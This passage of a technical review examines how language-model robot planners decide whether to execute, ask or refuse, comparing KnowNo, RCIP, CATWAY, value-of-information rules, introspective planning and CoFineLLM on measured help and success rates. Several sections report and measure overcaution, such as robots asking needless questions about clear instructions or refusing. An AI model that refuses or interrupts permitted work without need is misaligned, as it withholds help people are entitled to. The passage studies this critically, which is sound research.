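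- **Hallways.** Two cars must swap ends of a room through five hallways, each one car wide. The simulated human driver picks a hallway without announcing it, and the robot car can ask which.
- **Shared house.** A robot and a simulated person collect objects in a cluttered house. The robot has to predict which object the person will go for next and keep a metre away.

The other two tests used real robot arms and GPT-4V, a model that takes images as well as text:

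- **Sorting.** This is the task with the carrot, in which the robot infers a person's sorting rule from the objects already in three bins.
- **Handover.** A person hands an object to a robot with two arms and gives a loose instruction such as "sort the object". There are five bins, and any combination of them may be acceptable, which makes 31 possible intents.

The table gives the share of tasks with a correct plan and the share of steps at which the robot asked.

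| Test | Target | RCIP: correct / asked | KnowNo's rule: correct / asked | Never asks: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallways | 85% | 86% / 27% | 87% / 58% | 59% |
| Shared house | 85% | 86% / 0% | 88% / 58% | 61% |
| Sorting | 75% | 76% / 93% | 75% / 98% | 58% |
| Handover | 75% | 75% / 85% | 75% / 93% | 40% |

RCIP met its target in all four tests and asked for help less often than KnowNo's rule. The reduction was large in simulation but small on real robots, where RCIP still asked at 85% or more of steps. A likely reason is that the real robots' predictor, GPT-4V, had no training on these tasks, whereas the simulated robots' predictors had each learned from 10,000 scenarios.

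The result for the shared house is hard to explain. When RCIP doesn't ask, it takes the action with the highest confidence, as does the robot that never asks, and changing the temperature doesn't change which action that is. If RCIP asked at almost no steps, it should therefore have succeeded in about 61% of tasks, but the reported figure is 86%. The hallway result is a better guide to how many questions the method can avoid with a good predictor.

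Lidard and colleagues note that their guarantee, like KnowNo's, doesn't cover execution. The robot completed 67% of 30 handovers on the real arms. They also note that the guarantee assumes the possible intents form a finite list and that people can explain which one they have.

### Pricing each kind of mistake

A designer could use risk control to set a separate, stricter limit on unsafe actions, but certifying a low rate takes many hazardous calibration tasks. The alternative is to state how bad each outcome is and let the robot weigh it against its probability. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, does this for the moment at which a robot receives an instruction, before it plans any movement. The system sorts instructions into four conditions:

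- **Clear:** the robot can and may do it, and there is only one reading.
- **Ambiguous:** there are several readings, and they lead to different actions.
- **Infeasible:** it requires an object, place or ability that the robot lacks.
- **Unsafe:** it breaks a safety rule or comes from someone without authority to give it.

The robot can execute the instruction, ask about it or refuse it, whereas KnowNo and RCIP offer only acting and asking. Asking leaves the decision with the person. If someone tells the robot to put a metal bowl in the microwave and it asks whether they mean it, they can say yes, and the robot may then do it. Refusing prevents this, but when an instruction is merely ambiguous, refusing rejects a request that one answer would have clarified.

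Derner's loss matrix puts a number on every combination:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary question about a clear instruction and 20 for executing an unsafe instruction. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because the robot may carry it out if the person insists. According to Derner, the 2 fits a robot that gives in to insistence once in 20 times, since the question adds 1 and the risk of an unsafe action adds 1/20 of 20.

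For each action, the software multiplies the four losses by the probabilities of the four conditions and adds them up. The robot takes the action with the lowest total. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe, with probability 1 − p. Executing it has an expected loss of 20(1 − p), and asking has an expected loss of p + 2(1 − p). Executing is cheaper when

20(1 − p) < p + 2(1 − p), which gives 18(1 − p) < p, and so p > 18/19.

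The robot therefore has to be about 95% sure that the instruction is clear. If the alternative is an ambiguous instruction, the expected loss is 5(1 − p) for executing and p for asking, so the robot executes when p > 5/6, or about 83%.

The same comparison shows when to refuse. When the choice is between clear and unsafe, refusing costs 4p, which is less than the cost of asking if p is below 40%. The robot therefore refuses below 40% and asks from 40% to 95%. When the choice is between clear and ambiguous, it never refuses, because asking costs less than refusing in both cases.

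When all four conditions are possible, the robot executes if the probability of "clear" is greater than 5 times that of "ambiguous" plus 2 times that of "infeasible" plus 18 times that of "unsafe". A single confidence threshold can't replace this rule, because two instructions that are both 90% likely to be clear can call for different actions. If the other 10% is on "ambiguous", the robot executes because 0.90 is greater than 0.50. If it is on "unsafe", the robot asks because 0.90 is less than 1.80.

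An owner who thinks an unsafe action is worse than this can change the 20 to 100 without collecting new labels or refitting the probabilities. When the only possibilities are clear and unsafe, the probability of clear required to execute then rises from 18/19 to 98/99, so the robot asks more often. It doesn't refuse more often, because the boundary between asking and refusing doesn't depend on the cost of executing.

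### When ten votes always agree

To get probabilities for the four conditions, Derner first tried sampling the model's answer ten times and counting each answer as a vote for one condition. If all ten votes are for "clear", a plain count gives the other conditions a probability of zero, which is too confident. The usual correction adds a small number ν of imaginary votes to each condition, and the designer fits ν to labelled examples. The probability of a condition with n votes is then (n + ν)/(10 + 4ν).

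This creates a problem when votes are unanimous, because every instruction with ten votes for "clear" gets the same four probabilities and the robot treats them all alike. With the weights above, it executes all of them if 10 + ν > 5ν + 2ν + 18ν = 25ν, which means ν is below 10/24 (about 0.417), and asks about all of them if ν is above that value.

Derner tested three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a short reasoning step. All ten votes agreed on between 74% and 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model, so the rule was nearly a lookup table from the model's answer to an action. For two of the six versions, Claude Haiku and Gemma without reasoning, the fitted ν (0.562 and 0.447) was above the limit, and the robot executed no clear instructions in any test.

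When Derner refitted ν for Gemma on random resamples of the calibration data, it exceeded the limit in 51% of them, so the result was close to chance. The caution had some justification on household instructions, where 38 of Gemma's 199 unanimous votes for "clear" were wrong, but the robot couldn't tell which ones.

CATWAY therefore has the model rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1 in an eleventh answer. A logistic regression, a version of Platt scaling for several inputs and outcomes, combines these ratings with the votes to produce the four probabilities. Two instructions with ten votes each for "clear" can now get different probabilities if the model rates one as riskier. Derner fitted the regression to 432 labelled household instructions.

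Votes and ratings each lowered the loss. In cross-validation on the calibration data, the average loss per instruction was 0.251 with both, 0.349 without the ratings, and 0.475 without the votes.

### The household test

Derner then tested the system on 441 other household instructions. Most came from public collections, and he wrote the infeasible ones himself. The table shows the average loss per instruction across the six model versions, calculated with the loss matrix above.

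| Method | Model answers per decision | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 |
| One fitted threshold on the top probability | 10 | 0.367 |
| Conformal sets over the four conditions | 10 | 0.399 |
| Prompt that states the loss matrix | 1 | 0.573 |
| Model writes a plan with no check | 1 | 0.816 |
| Prompt that asks for "execute", "ask" or "refuse" | 1 | 0.827 |

CATWAY's lead over the last three methods was statistically significant for every version of every model. However, it used eleven model answers per decision instead of one and, unlike the prompts, was fitted to labelled data. The conformal sets and the single threshold are a fairer comparison, because Derner fitted them to the same data. CATWAY's lead over these was significant only for Claude Haiku and Gemma without reasoning. A variant of CATWAY that used only two model answers per decision had an average loss of 0.325.

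CATWAY's lower loss came partly from more caution. It executed 72% of the clear instructions and asked questions about 29% of all instructions, compared with 92% and 23% for the simplest prompt. This trade-off works well under this loss matrix but may not suit someone who finds interruptions more annoying. With a matrix that penalized questions more heavily, CATWAY's average loss rose to 0.432.

CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in the tests. Of these, 96 were household instructions and 46 came from two other robot settings, in which Derner tested the system without refitting it. CATWAY's six versions made 852 decisions about these instructions, refusing at once in 849 and asking in three. The conformal sets also led to no unsafe executions, and the simplest prompt led to one, so this good record doesn't distinguish CATWAY from the other methods. With only 142 instructions,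 the true rate of unsafe execution for any one version could still be as high as 2.1%.

One unsafe execution adds at most 0.008 to the average penalty over 2,646 household decisions, so nearly all of the simplest prompt's average of 0.827 came from mistakes with smaller penalties, such as executing ambiguous instructions. The test supports the claim that CATWAY handles such cases better, but it contains too few unsafe executions to show that CATWAY is safer.

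The setting was also narrow, because the models only read descriptions of scenes and no robot moved. All three models were among the smaller, less expensive ones in their families. Derner chose the losses himself without asking anyone who runs such a robot, though CATWAY still beat the three prompted methods in at least 17 of 18 household comparisons under every other loss matrix he tried. He selected CATWAY from 120 variants using only calibration data, but he had drawn up the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results, which may make CATWAY look better than it is. The replies to the robot's questions were scripted, and a real person who wants something unsafe may argue more cleverly than the scripted "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead."

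### What an answer is worth

Derner's matrix assigns a fixed penalty to asking a question. Value-of-information rules also estimate how much the answer would help. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states the rule for software agents. For each possible answer, the agent estimates the value of the best action it could then take, and it averages these values weighted by the probability of each answer. The value of the question is this average minus the value of the best action available now. The agent asks only if the question's value is greater than the penalty for asking.

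Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its owner means the plastic bowl, and asking a question carries a loss of 1. If the wrong bowl would ruin a microwave, a loss of 100, acting without asking has an expected loss of 10. A correct answer would remove that expected loss, so the robot should ask. If the robot is instead 90% sure which of two mugs its owner means, and the wrong mug carries a loss of 2, the expected loss is 0.2 and the robot should pick the likelier mug without asking. A question also has no value when its answer can't change the action, which is why RCIP's robot doesn't ask whether its owner meant "vegetables" or "produce".

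Dong and colleagues compared this rule with asking until the model's stated confidence reaches a threshold. In a guessing game that mixed low stakes (animals) with high stakes (medical diagnoses), the rule earned 14.14 points, compared with 11.49 for the best threshold. Across all tasks and penalties for asking, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning.

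*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the user corrects a mistake afterwards. The agent can then learn from acting as well as from asking, and it may be less burdensome to act and be corrected than to ask first. In the paper's question-answering test, its system was the only one that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct it. A household robot can rely on later correction if it might fetch the wrong mug, but not if it might put a metal bowl in the microwave, because the correction could come too late.

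They also tested the system on household planning, in a text simulation with over 230 objects where an assistant prepares meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given other users' preferences as examples, the system satisfied 56% of a new user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, the system satisfied 49.5%, about the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

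Each question in this test carried a penalty of only 0.0005, where satisfying every preference earned 1, so the assistant must have stopped asking mainly because it predicted that further answers would change little. The test is weaker evidence of how the rule would behave if questions were a real burden. The system also plans only one question ahead, and in this test it had to ask all its questions before starting work.

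For a physical robot, the benefit of asking for help and the burden on the person can both be measured in time. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a robot that practises tasks and can call a person to reset the scene. Each success was worth 50 seconds of robot time, and each requested reset took 8.8 seconds of the person's time. If both kinds of time count equally, the robot should call only when a reset would raise its chance of success by more than 17.6 percentage points. If the person's time counts ten times as much, the robot should never call, because the required gain would exceed 100 points.

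### Guarantees without prices, prices without guarantees

Conformal prediction and risk control work even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but they limit only how often mistakes happen. Expected-cost rules also account for how serious the mistakes are, but they depend entirely on the probabilities. Suppose the model gives a group of instructions a 96% chance of being clear and a 4% chance of being unsafe, when 10% of them are in fact unsafe. Since 96% is above the threshold of 18/19, the robot executes them all, with an average loss of 2.0, whereas asking would have given an average loss of 1.1. The rule includes no check that would reveal the error. This risk is greatest for the worst outcomes, because a large loss pushes the threshold close to certainty, where a few percentage points determine whether the robot asks and labelled examples of failure are rare.

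A designer can combine a loss matrix with a cap on risk. Derner tried a version of CATWAY that follows the loss matrix but never executes an instruction if its estimated probability of being unsafe is over a cap. He set the cap so that at most 2% of the unsafe calibration instructions would get past it. The average household loss barely changed, from 0.277 to 0.278. This doesn't yet guarantee a 2% limit, because Learn-then-Test would need at least 149 unsafe instructions to certify one with 95% confidence, even if none of them got through, and Derner's calibration set had 95.

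## Experiments on how often language planners ask, and whether they should

The number of questions a robot asks depends on its language model, its tasks and the success rate its designer wants, so researchers have to measure it. The first measurements came with KnowNo in 2023, and most later tests include KnowNo as a baseline. Researchers have since moved from counting questions to checking whether the robot asked in the right cases.

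### KnowNo in simulation and on real robots

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with five simpler methods, using Google's PaLM 2 for all of them:

- Simple Set adds options in order of raw confidence until their total reaches a target.
- Ensemble Set does the same with the share of 20 runs that chose each option.
- Prompt Set has the model write out the set itself.
- Binary has the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain".
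- No Help always carries out the top option.

In simulation, a robot arm had bowls and blocks in front of it and received instructions that were vague in one of three ways. Some used an unusual word for an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), some left the number open ("a few blocks"), and some left the position open ("next to the green bowl" when the person had a particular side in mind). Each method ran 200 trials with each kind of instruction. KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the 85% target overall, while the other methods strayed further from it as the instructions became more ambiguous. Prompt Set, Binary and No Help don't let a designer set the success rate.

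The researchers then varied the target success rate from 75% to 99%. At equal success rates, KnowNo asked less often than Simple Set, by up to 24% in the more ambiguous tasks. Binary, which needs no calibration data, also did well at some success rates.

The real-robot experiments compared KnowNo with Simple Set and No Help. Simple Set's target was tuned in simulation so that it would produce as many correct plans as KnowNo and differ only in how much help it asked for.

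| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Food sorting | No Help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No Help | 62% | 51% | never |

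In food sorting, KnowNo and Simple Set each ran 50 trials with three items to sort. KnowNo asked considerably fewer questions than Simple Set, but because each trial involved several decisions, it still asked at least once in 46 trials, compared with all 50 for Simple Set. Under either method, someone would have to stay nearby to answer.

In the kitchen, asking questions raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, a gain of about 25 correct plans per 100 tasks from 67 questions. Without questions, the robot's first choice was wrong in 38 of 100 tasks. If the tasks were equally hard for both methods, its first choice was therefore already right in at least 29 of the 67 tasks where it asked. Some of those questions may still have been justified, since a robot that would pick the plastic bowl only by luck should ask. The table doesn't show how many of the correct first choices were lucky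 guesses and how many followed from clear instructions.

How often the planner asked also depended on the language model. With GPT-3.5, it asked in 86% of the kitchen tasks. With PaLM 2, it asked in 67%, both with the original model and with a version given extra training to follow instructions. The extra training reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, but mostly by shortening sets of three or four options, and the planner still asks when a set has two.

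### What success and help rates leave out

Liang and colleagues argue that these two rates can miss bad behaviour. Suppose someone asks for "the soda" and the robot's set contains the Coke, the Sprite and an apple. The robot asks for help and the set contains the right drink, so neither rate shows a problem, but it is foolish to include the apple in the question. A low help rate isn't necessarily good either, because a robot should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous.

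They therefore added measures that compare the robot's set with the options that really fit the instruction:

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Over-asking | The robot asks although the instruction was clear | Clear tasks |
| Over-stepping | The robot acts with confidence and is wrong | Tasks in which it doesn't ask |
| Exact sets | The set holds every valid option and nothing else | All tasks |
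| Non-compliant sets | The set includes an option that doesn't fit the instruction | All tasks |
| Unsafe options | The set includes an unsafe option | All tasks |
| Unsafe actions | The robot is certain about an unsafe action | All tasks |

Interpreting the over-stepping rate requires the help rate as well. A robot that acts alone in 10 tasks and gets 3 wrong has an over-stepping rate of 30%. A robot that acts alone in 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong has a rate of 20%, although it makes many more mistakes.

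A robot with a perfect exact-set score can still ask needless questions, because it asks even when the person would be happy with any option in the set.

### Explaining before scoring

Liang and colleagues propose introspective planning, in which the language model writes down its reasoning before it scores the options. The reasoning follows worked examples from a collection that the designer builds in advance.

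1. The designer collects example tasks (400 in the main tests) and marks which options are valid in each.
2. The language model receives each task with its valid options and writes an explanation of why they are valid. The software stores the explanation under a numerical summary of the instruction's meaning.
3. When a new instruction arrives, the software finds the three stored instructions closest in meaning and adds their explanations to the prompt.
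4. The model lists possible next steps and explains which of them fit the instruction and are safe.
5. In direct prediction, the model then names the valid options itself. In the conformal version, it scores the option letters, and a calibrated threshold selects the set as in KnowNo.

Suppose someone says "place the tray in the oven" when there is a metal tray and a plastic one. An explanation from a similar task might be that plastic melts, and the model can use the same reasoning to rule out the plastic tray. If explanations like this raise the model's confidence in the right options during calibration, the threshold for keeping an option rises, which makes wrong options easier to exclude.

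In one test, GPT-4 Turbo planned 200 kitchen tasks like KnowNo's, with a target of 85% for the conformal methods. The reported percentages imply that 63 of the instructions were clear and 137 were ambiguous, which makes it possible to work out where each method asked:

| Method | Asked, all tasks | Asked, clear tasks | Asked, ambiguous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 72.0% | 30 of 63 | 114 of 137 |
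| Introspective, conformal | 60.5% | 2 of 63 | 119 of 137 |
| Introspective, direct | 68.5% | 2 of 63 | 135 of 137 |

KnowNo and direct prediction had similar help rates, but KnowNo asked about nearly half of the clear instructions and failed to ask about 23 of the ambiguous ones. Direct prediction asked almost all its questions about ambiguous instructions. A robot that asked about every ambiguous instruction and no others would have had a help rate of 68.5%, so pushing the rate much lower would have made the robot worse.

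The main test used 200 further tasks with more hazards, such as plastic trays near ovens and metal bowls near microwaves. These are the results with GPT-4 Turbo, again with a target of 85% for the conformal methods:

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct | Prompt Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% |
| Asked, share of tasks | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
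| Over-asking | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| Over-stepping | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Exact sets | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% | 73.5% |
| Non-compliant sets | 51.0% | 27.5% | 5.5% | 11.5% |
| Unsafe options | 7.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Unsafe actions | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.5% |

KnowNo and the conformal version of introspective planning use the same kind of threshold, so the difference between them comes from introspective planning's explanations. The explanations reduced over-asking from 51.3% to 6.4%, and from 88.5% to 9.0% when the planner used the weaker GPT-3.5. The rates of unsafe actions are too close to rank the methods, since they correspond to two, three, one and five tasks out of 200. In a separate test with only safety-critical tasks, 64% of KnowNo's sets included an unsafe option, compared with 6% for direct prediction.

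The over-asking figures in the main test don't quite fit the others. They are all consistent with 78 clear tasks, which would leave 122 ambiguous ones. But direct prediction asked in 135 tasks, more than the number of ambiguous tasks, while reportedly never asking in a clear one. The researchers must have counted clear tasks or questions differently for the two measures. This can't explain the gap between KnowNo and introspective planning, which is too large, and the earlier test, whose counts are consistent, shows a similar gap.

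Much of the benefit seems to depend on giving the model the right answers when it writes the stored explanations. Retrieval-Q-CoT, an existing method that also retrieves explanations but has the model write them without the answers, over-stepped in 26.1% of cases, compared with 3.8% for direct prediction. Liang and colleagues found that some of Retrieval-Q-CoT's explanations were misleading. A collection of 100 to 200 tasks worked about as well as one of 400, so the labelling need not be extensive. Direct prediction also kept its lead when the researchers changed the mix of instructions and the objects in the scene.

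### What a guarantee costs

Direct prediction beat the conformal version on every measure in the table except the number of questions, where lower isn't always better. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which conformal prediction is more conservative but provides a guarantee that direct prediction lacks.

Some of the gap comes from the 85% target, which tolerates some confident mistakes. Raising the target reduces over-stepping but makes the sets larger.

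Another likely cause is that the model's letter probabilities describe which single option is correct, and they have to add up to 1. Suppose three trays are all safe for baking and the model gives them 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. With a threshold of 0.15, only the first tray remains and the robot uses it without asking, even if the model's explanation lists all three as suitable. In direct prediction, the model can list all three. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of letter probabilities. They tried calibrating the model's confidence in whole combinations of valid options instead, but the resulting sets were too conservative to be useful.

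A designer could also obtain a guarantee for direct prediction. Because it is a fixed procedure, the designer can estimate its failure rate from test tasks in the same way that Learn-then-Test checks a single threshold. Direct prediction succeeded in 193 of 200 tasks. If these tasks were independent draws from the population the robot will face, and nobody adjusted the method after seeing them, its true success rate is at least 93% with 95% confidence. This guarantee is stronger than the 85% that conformal prediction aimed for and relies on much the same assumptions about the person and the tasks.

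Direct prediction gives the designer no way to choose the success rate. If it had succeeded in only 80% of tasks and the owner wanted 90%, the designer would have had no threshold to lower, and would have had to change the prompt or the model and test again on new tasks. In this experiment, then, the extra mistakes were a tradeoff for having an adjustable threshold on letter probabilities, more than for the guarantee itself.

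### Training a planner to leave one option

Introspective planning changes the prompt and leaves the model alone. In *CoFineLLM* (November 2025), Wang and colleagues retrain the model so that its prediction sets more often contain a single option. Ordinary training raises the model's confidence in the right action without regard to the threshold that will later decide whether the robot asks. They add a second term to the training loss that takes the threshold into account:

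L = L_CE + λ · L_CP

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p_right, where p_right is the model's confidence in the right action. The weight λ sets the importance of the new term, which for a single decision is

L_CP = max(0, p_rival − δ) if p_right ≥ δ, and 0 otherwise.

Here p_rival is the model's highest confidence in any wrong action, and δ is the threshold for entering the prediction set. The new term is positive only if the right action and a wrong one are both in the set, which is exactly when the robot would ask an avoidable question. If the right action is missing, the new term is zero and only the usual loss raises the model's confidence in that action.

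In the microwave example, the plastic bowl had a confidence of 0.55, the metal bowl had 0.30 and the threshold was 0.15. If the plastic bowl is correct, the new penalty term is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15. Training lowers this penalty by reducing the metal bowl's confidence, and the penalty is zero once that confidence is at or below the threshold.

The threshold depends on the model, which changes during training, so the software recalibrates the threshold at regular intervals on a separate set of missions. The software also replaces the sudden switch at p_right = δ with a smooth curve, because training requires a loss that changes gradually. Calibration after training works as in KnowNo, so the guarantee is unaffected.

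The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, in a simulated grid world with 36 free squares. The model steered a robot among coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors by choosing among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Each mission was an instruction like "put the yellow ball next to the red key". The model trained on 4,000 missions and was tested on 400 others. The comparison model had the same training without the new term.

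| Target | Asked, share of steps: ordinary / CoFineLLM | Missions with no question: ordinary / CoFineLLM | Correct missions: ordinary / CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% / 1.0% | 76.3% / 92.2% | 96.1% / 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% / 4.4% | 60.0% / 70.3% | 97.3% / 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% / 9.7% | 41.2% / 49.8% | 98.7% / 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% / 13.3% | 37.8% / 38.3% | 98.8% / 99.0% |

At the 95% target used in training, the new term reduced questions from 12.7% to 9.7% of steps and raised the share of missions with no question from 41.2% to 49.8%. The untrained model kept all six actions and asked at every step, so most of the reduction in questions came from ordinary training. The benefit of the new term was larger at lower targets and almost disappeared at 96%. The model trained with the new term also asked less than the comparison model in a grid world with other objects.

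With an older loss that has a similar purpose but was designed for image classifiers, the robot asked for help at every step. The untrained model was so confident in its wrong answers that changing the model barely changed this loss, which left almost no signal for training. The cross-entropy term in CoFineLLM avoids this problem.

Both trained models completed far more missions correctly than their targets required. With the target at 85%, CoFineLLM's robot was correct in 97% of missions and asked at only 1% of steps. If a designer who wanted 95% success had set the target to 95%, the robot would have asked almost ten times as many questions for less than two extra points of success. A likely reason is that a mission can be completed in several ways, while calibration follows one correct plan for each, so a robot that departs from that plan can still succeed. The extra margin protects against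 failure, but the person has to answer more questions.

These missions generally named their objects by colour and type, so a planner that understood a mission should have acted without asking. Nearly every question reflected the model's weakness and was worth eliminating. A household instruction, however, may say only "the bowl" when there are two. The new term still penalises the model for keeping both bowls in the set, because the training data label only one as right. Training on many such examples could teach a planner to guess in cases where it should ask. The cross-entropy term counteracts this by rewarding calibrated probabilities, but the grid world experiments could not show which effect would be stronger.

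### Many robots and many decisions

Wang and colleagues' system for teams of robots had the lowest help rates of any conformal planner in 2024. They tested it in a household simulator on 110 missions, such as delivering food and utensils to different places, with teams of 1, 3, 10 or 15 robots. In these tests, when the planner was unsure, it asked a person for help without first trying a different order of robots.

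| Language model | Asked, 90% target | Asked, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4.4% of decisions | 8.1% of decisions |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9% of decisions | 15.6% of decisions |
| Llama 2 7B | 25% of decisions | 40% of decisions |

With GPT-3.5, the teams completed 94.6% of missions at the 90% target and 96.6% at the 95% target. The help rates look much better than KnowNo's, but they are per decision, and each mission involves many decisions. If each decision in a 20-decision mission has an independent 4.4% chance of leading to a question, about 60% of such missions involve at least one question. The missions also specified which object should go where, so there was less for a person to clarify than in KnowNo's kitchen tasks.

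Instead of having robots take turns, a planner can treat the team as one robot and choose a joint action for everyone. With 28 possible actions per robot, two robots have 784 joint actions and 15 have about 5 × 10²¹, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two approaches only for pairs. With Llama 3 8B and a 90% target, the planner that took turns asked for help in 8% of decisions and the joint planner in 30%. A joint decision covers two robots, so it has two chances to need help, but that would raise the 8% only to about 15%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the longer list of options.

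Having the language model propose only four options, as in KnowNo, also failed more often as teams grew. GPT-3.5's four proposed joint actions included a valid one at 95% of steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten.

Wang and colleagues tried a different order of robots in five three-robot missions where the planner had been unsure. The planner no longer needed to ask a question in two of them, though five missions are a small sample.

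### Clear and ambiguous versions of the same task

Giving a planner the same task with and without a key detail directly tests whether it detects ambiguity. Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 such pairs for a kitchen robot in *AmbiK*, with language models drafting them and people checking them. For example, in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, the clear instruction is to make coffee in "a ceramic mug", and the ambiguous one is to make it in "a mug". A planner that responds to ambiguity should produce a larger prediction set for the ambiguous instruction.

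They calibrated KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 100 tasks each and tested each on 800. LofreeCP uses repeated samples instead of token probabilities, and LAP adds a feasibility check to KnowNo. The table gives the share of pairs in which the ambiguous version got the larger set.

| Language model | KnowNo | LAP | LofreeCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27% | 18% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 16% | 15% | 20% |
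| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 40% | 44% |

The article's text gives even lower figures than its table, with only LofreeCP above 10%, but both show that the methods failed in most pairs. A robot using them typically asked about almost everything or almost nothing, whichever version it received. Binary, which has the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain", captured what the person wanted more often than the conformal methods in most settings.

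When Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5 on its original kitchen tasks, it reached 79% success and asked for help in 80% of tasks, close to the published results. A faulty reimplementation therefore probably doesn't explain its poor results on AmbiK. AmbiK's tasks are harder, with plans of several steps and long lists of objects, whereas KnowNo's scenes had only three or four objects. The coverage guarantee can't prevent this kind of failure because it doesn't require larger prediction sets for ambiguous instructions.

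KnowNo also erred in opposite directions across tests. It asked too often in Liang and colleagues' tests, while on AmbiK most methods rarely asked, because the models, especially the GPT models, gave nearly all their confidence to one option. A designer therefore can't assume that a conformal planner will err toward asking.

These studies also disagree about when a robot should ask. Ivanova and colleagues want a question whenever the answer depends on personal preference, as it does in 42% of their pairs. They count a question as an error if common sense or safety knowledge settles the matter, though they consider needless questions about safety less annoying. For the microwave instruction, Ren and colleagues want the robot to ask which bowl the person means. Liang and colleagues count the same question as over-asking when the choice is between a metal and a plastic bowl, because only the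 plastic one is safe. These labeling choices may explain some of the difference between published over-asking rates.

### Feasibility checks and better questions

Planners ask some questions because they keep options that the robot could never carry out. *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment of Large Language Model Planners* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) adjusts the confidence in each option with a feasibility score. The score reflects whether the objects in the option are present and the language model's confidence that the action is possible and safe.

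For example, if the model gives the metal bowl a confidence of 0.30 but only a 10% chance of being safe in the microwave, the adjusted score is the product, 0.03. Calibration then uses these adjusted scores. In tests with a real robot, this reduced the help rate by over a third compared with earlier methods at a success rate of 70%. But on AmbiK, it was no better than KnowNo at telling ambiguous instructions from clear ones. This makes sense because a ceramic mug and a glass mug are equally feasible, so a feasibility score doesn't help distinguish them.

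A robot should respond differently to an impossible instruction than to an ambiguous one. In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) first estimate whether the language model is uncertain about a command. If it is, the model decides whether the command is ambiguous or infeasible, and the robot asks a question only if it is ambiguous. They tested the system on a labelled collection of commands and in a simulation of a robot moving objects on a table. Ivanova and colleagues object that the collection counts requests like "cook something delicious" as ambiguous, although a robot could satisfy them in many ways without asking.

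*SG-CoT* (2026) focuses on what the robot should ask. Its language model looks up objects and their relations in a scene graph, a structured map of the surroundings, until it finds the cause of the ambiguity. In the bowl example, the robot could then ask about the two bowls instead of making a general request for help. Ivanova and colleagues' tests don't measure how well a robot chooses what to ask, because most of the methods they compared have no specific method for wording questions.

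### Tests with models from 2026

Most of the results above come from models that are two or more generations old. Derner's household test from November 2026, which used Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, comes closest to repeating them with current models. About 20% of its instructions were ambiguous, and these came from AmbiK. CATWAY asked questions about 29% of all instructions, so at least three in ten of its questions were about unambiguous ones. With the simplest prompt, the models asked questions about 23%, so the minimum was about one in seven. Newer models therefore still ask needless questions, although CATWAY's weights for different mistakes encourage some of them.

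Derner also checked the labels by choosing an action for a sample of instructions before looking at the intended answer. He agreed with all 150 labels for infeasible instructions and with 119 of 123 labels in the safety collections. He agreed less often on AmbiK, with 34 of 40 instructions meant to be clear and 36 of 40 meant to be ambiguous. He had also left out the AmbiK pairs that offered a choice between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because he thought a sensible assistant would pick one. That rule would seem to exclude the two mugs that Ivanova and colleagues use to illustrate AmbiK. If people who study the subject disagree about one instruction in eight, a planner's over-asking rate can't be known much more precisely than that.

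*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a related decision, whether to accept or withhold GPT-5.2's translations of English instructions into temporal logic. Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach the door within ten seconds", and planning software can follow it exactly. When the system withholds a translation, a robot could ask the person to rephrase. Calibration limits the share of all instructions for which the system accepts a wrong translation.

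GPT-5.2 got 48% of the translations wrong when the target was a logic that includes time limits. With a 10% limit on errors, the system accepted 34.7% of the instructions. A perfect confidence score would have let it accept about 62%, and a useless one about 21%, so the score was informative but far from ideal. The model made even more errors in a simpler logic without time limits. No threshold met the 10% limit there, so the system withheld every translation.

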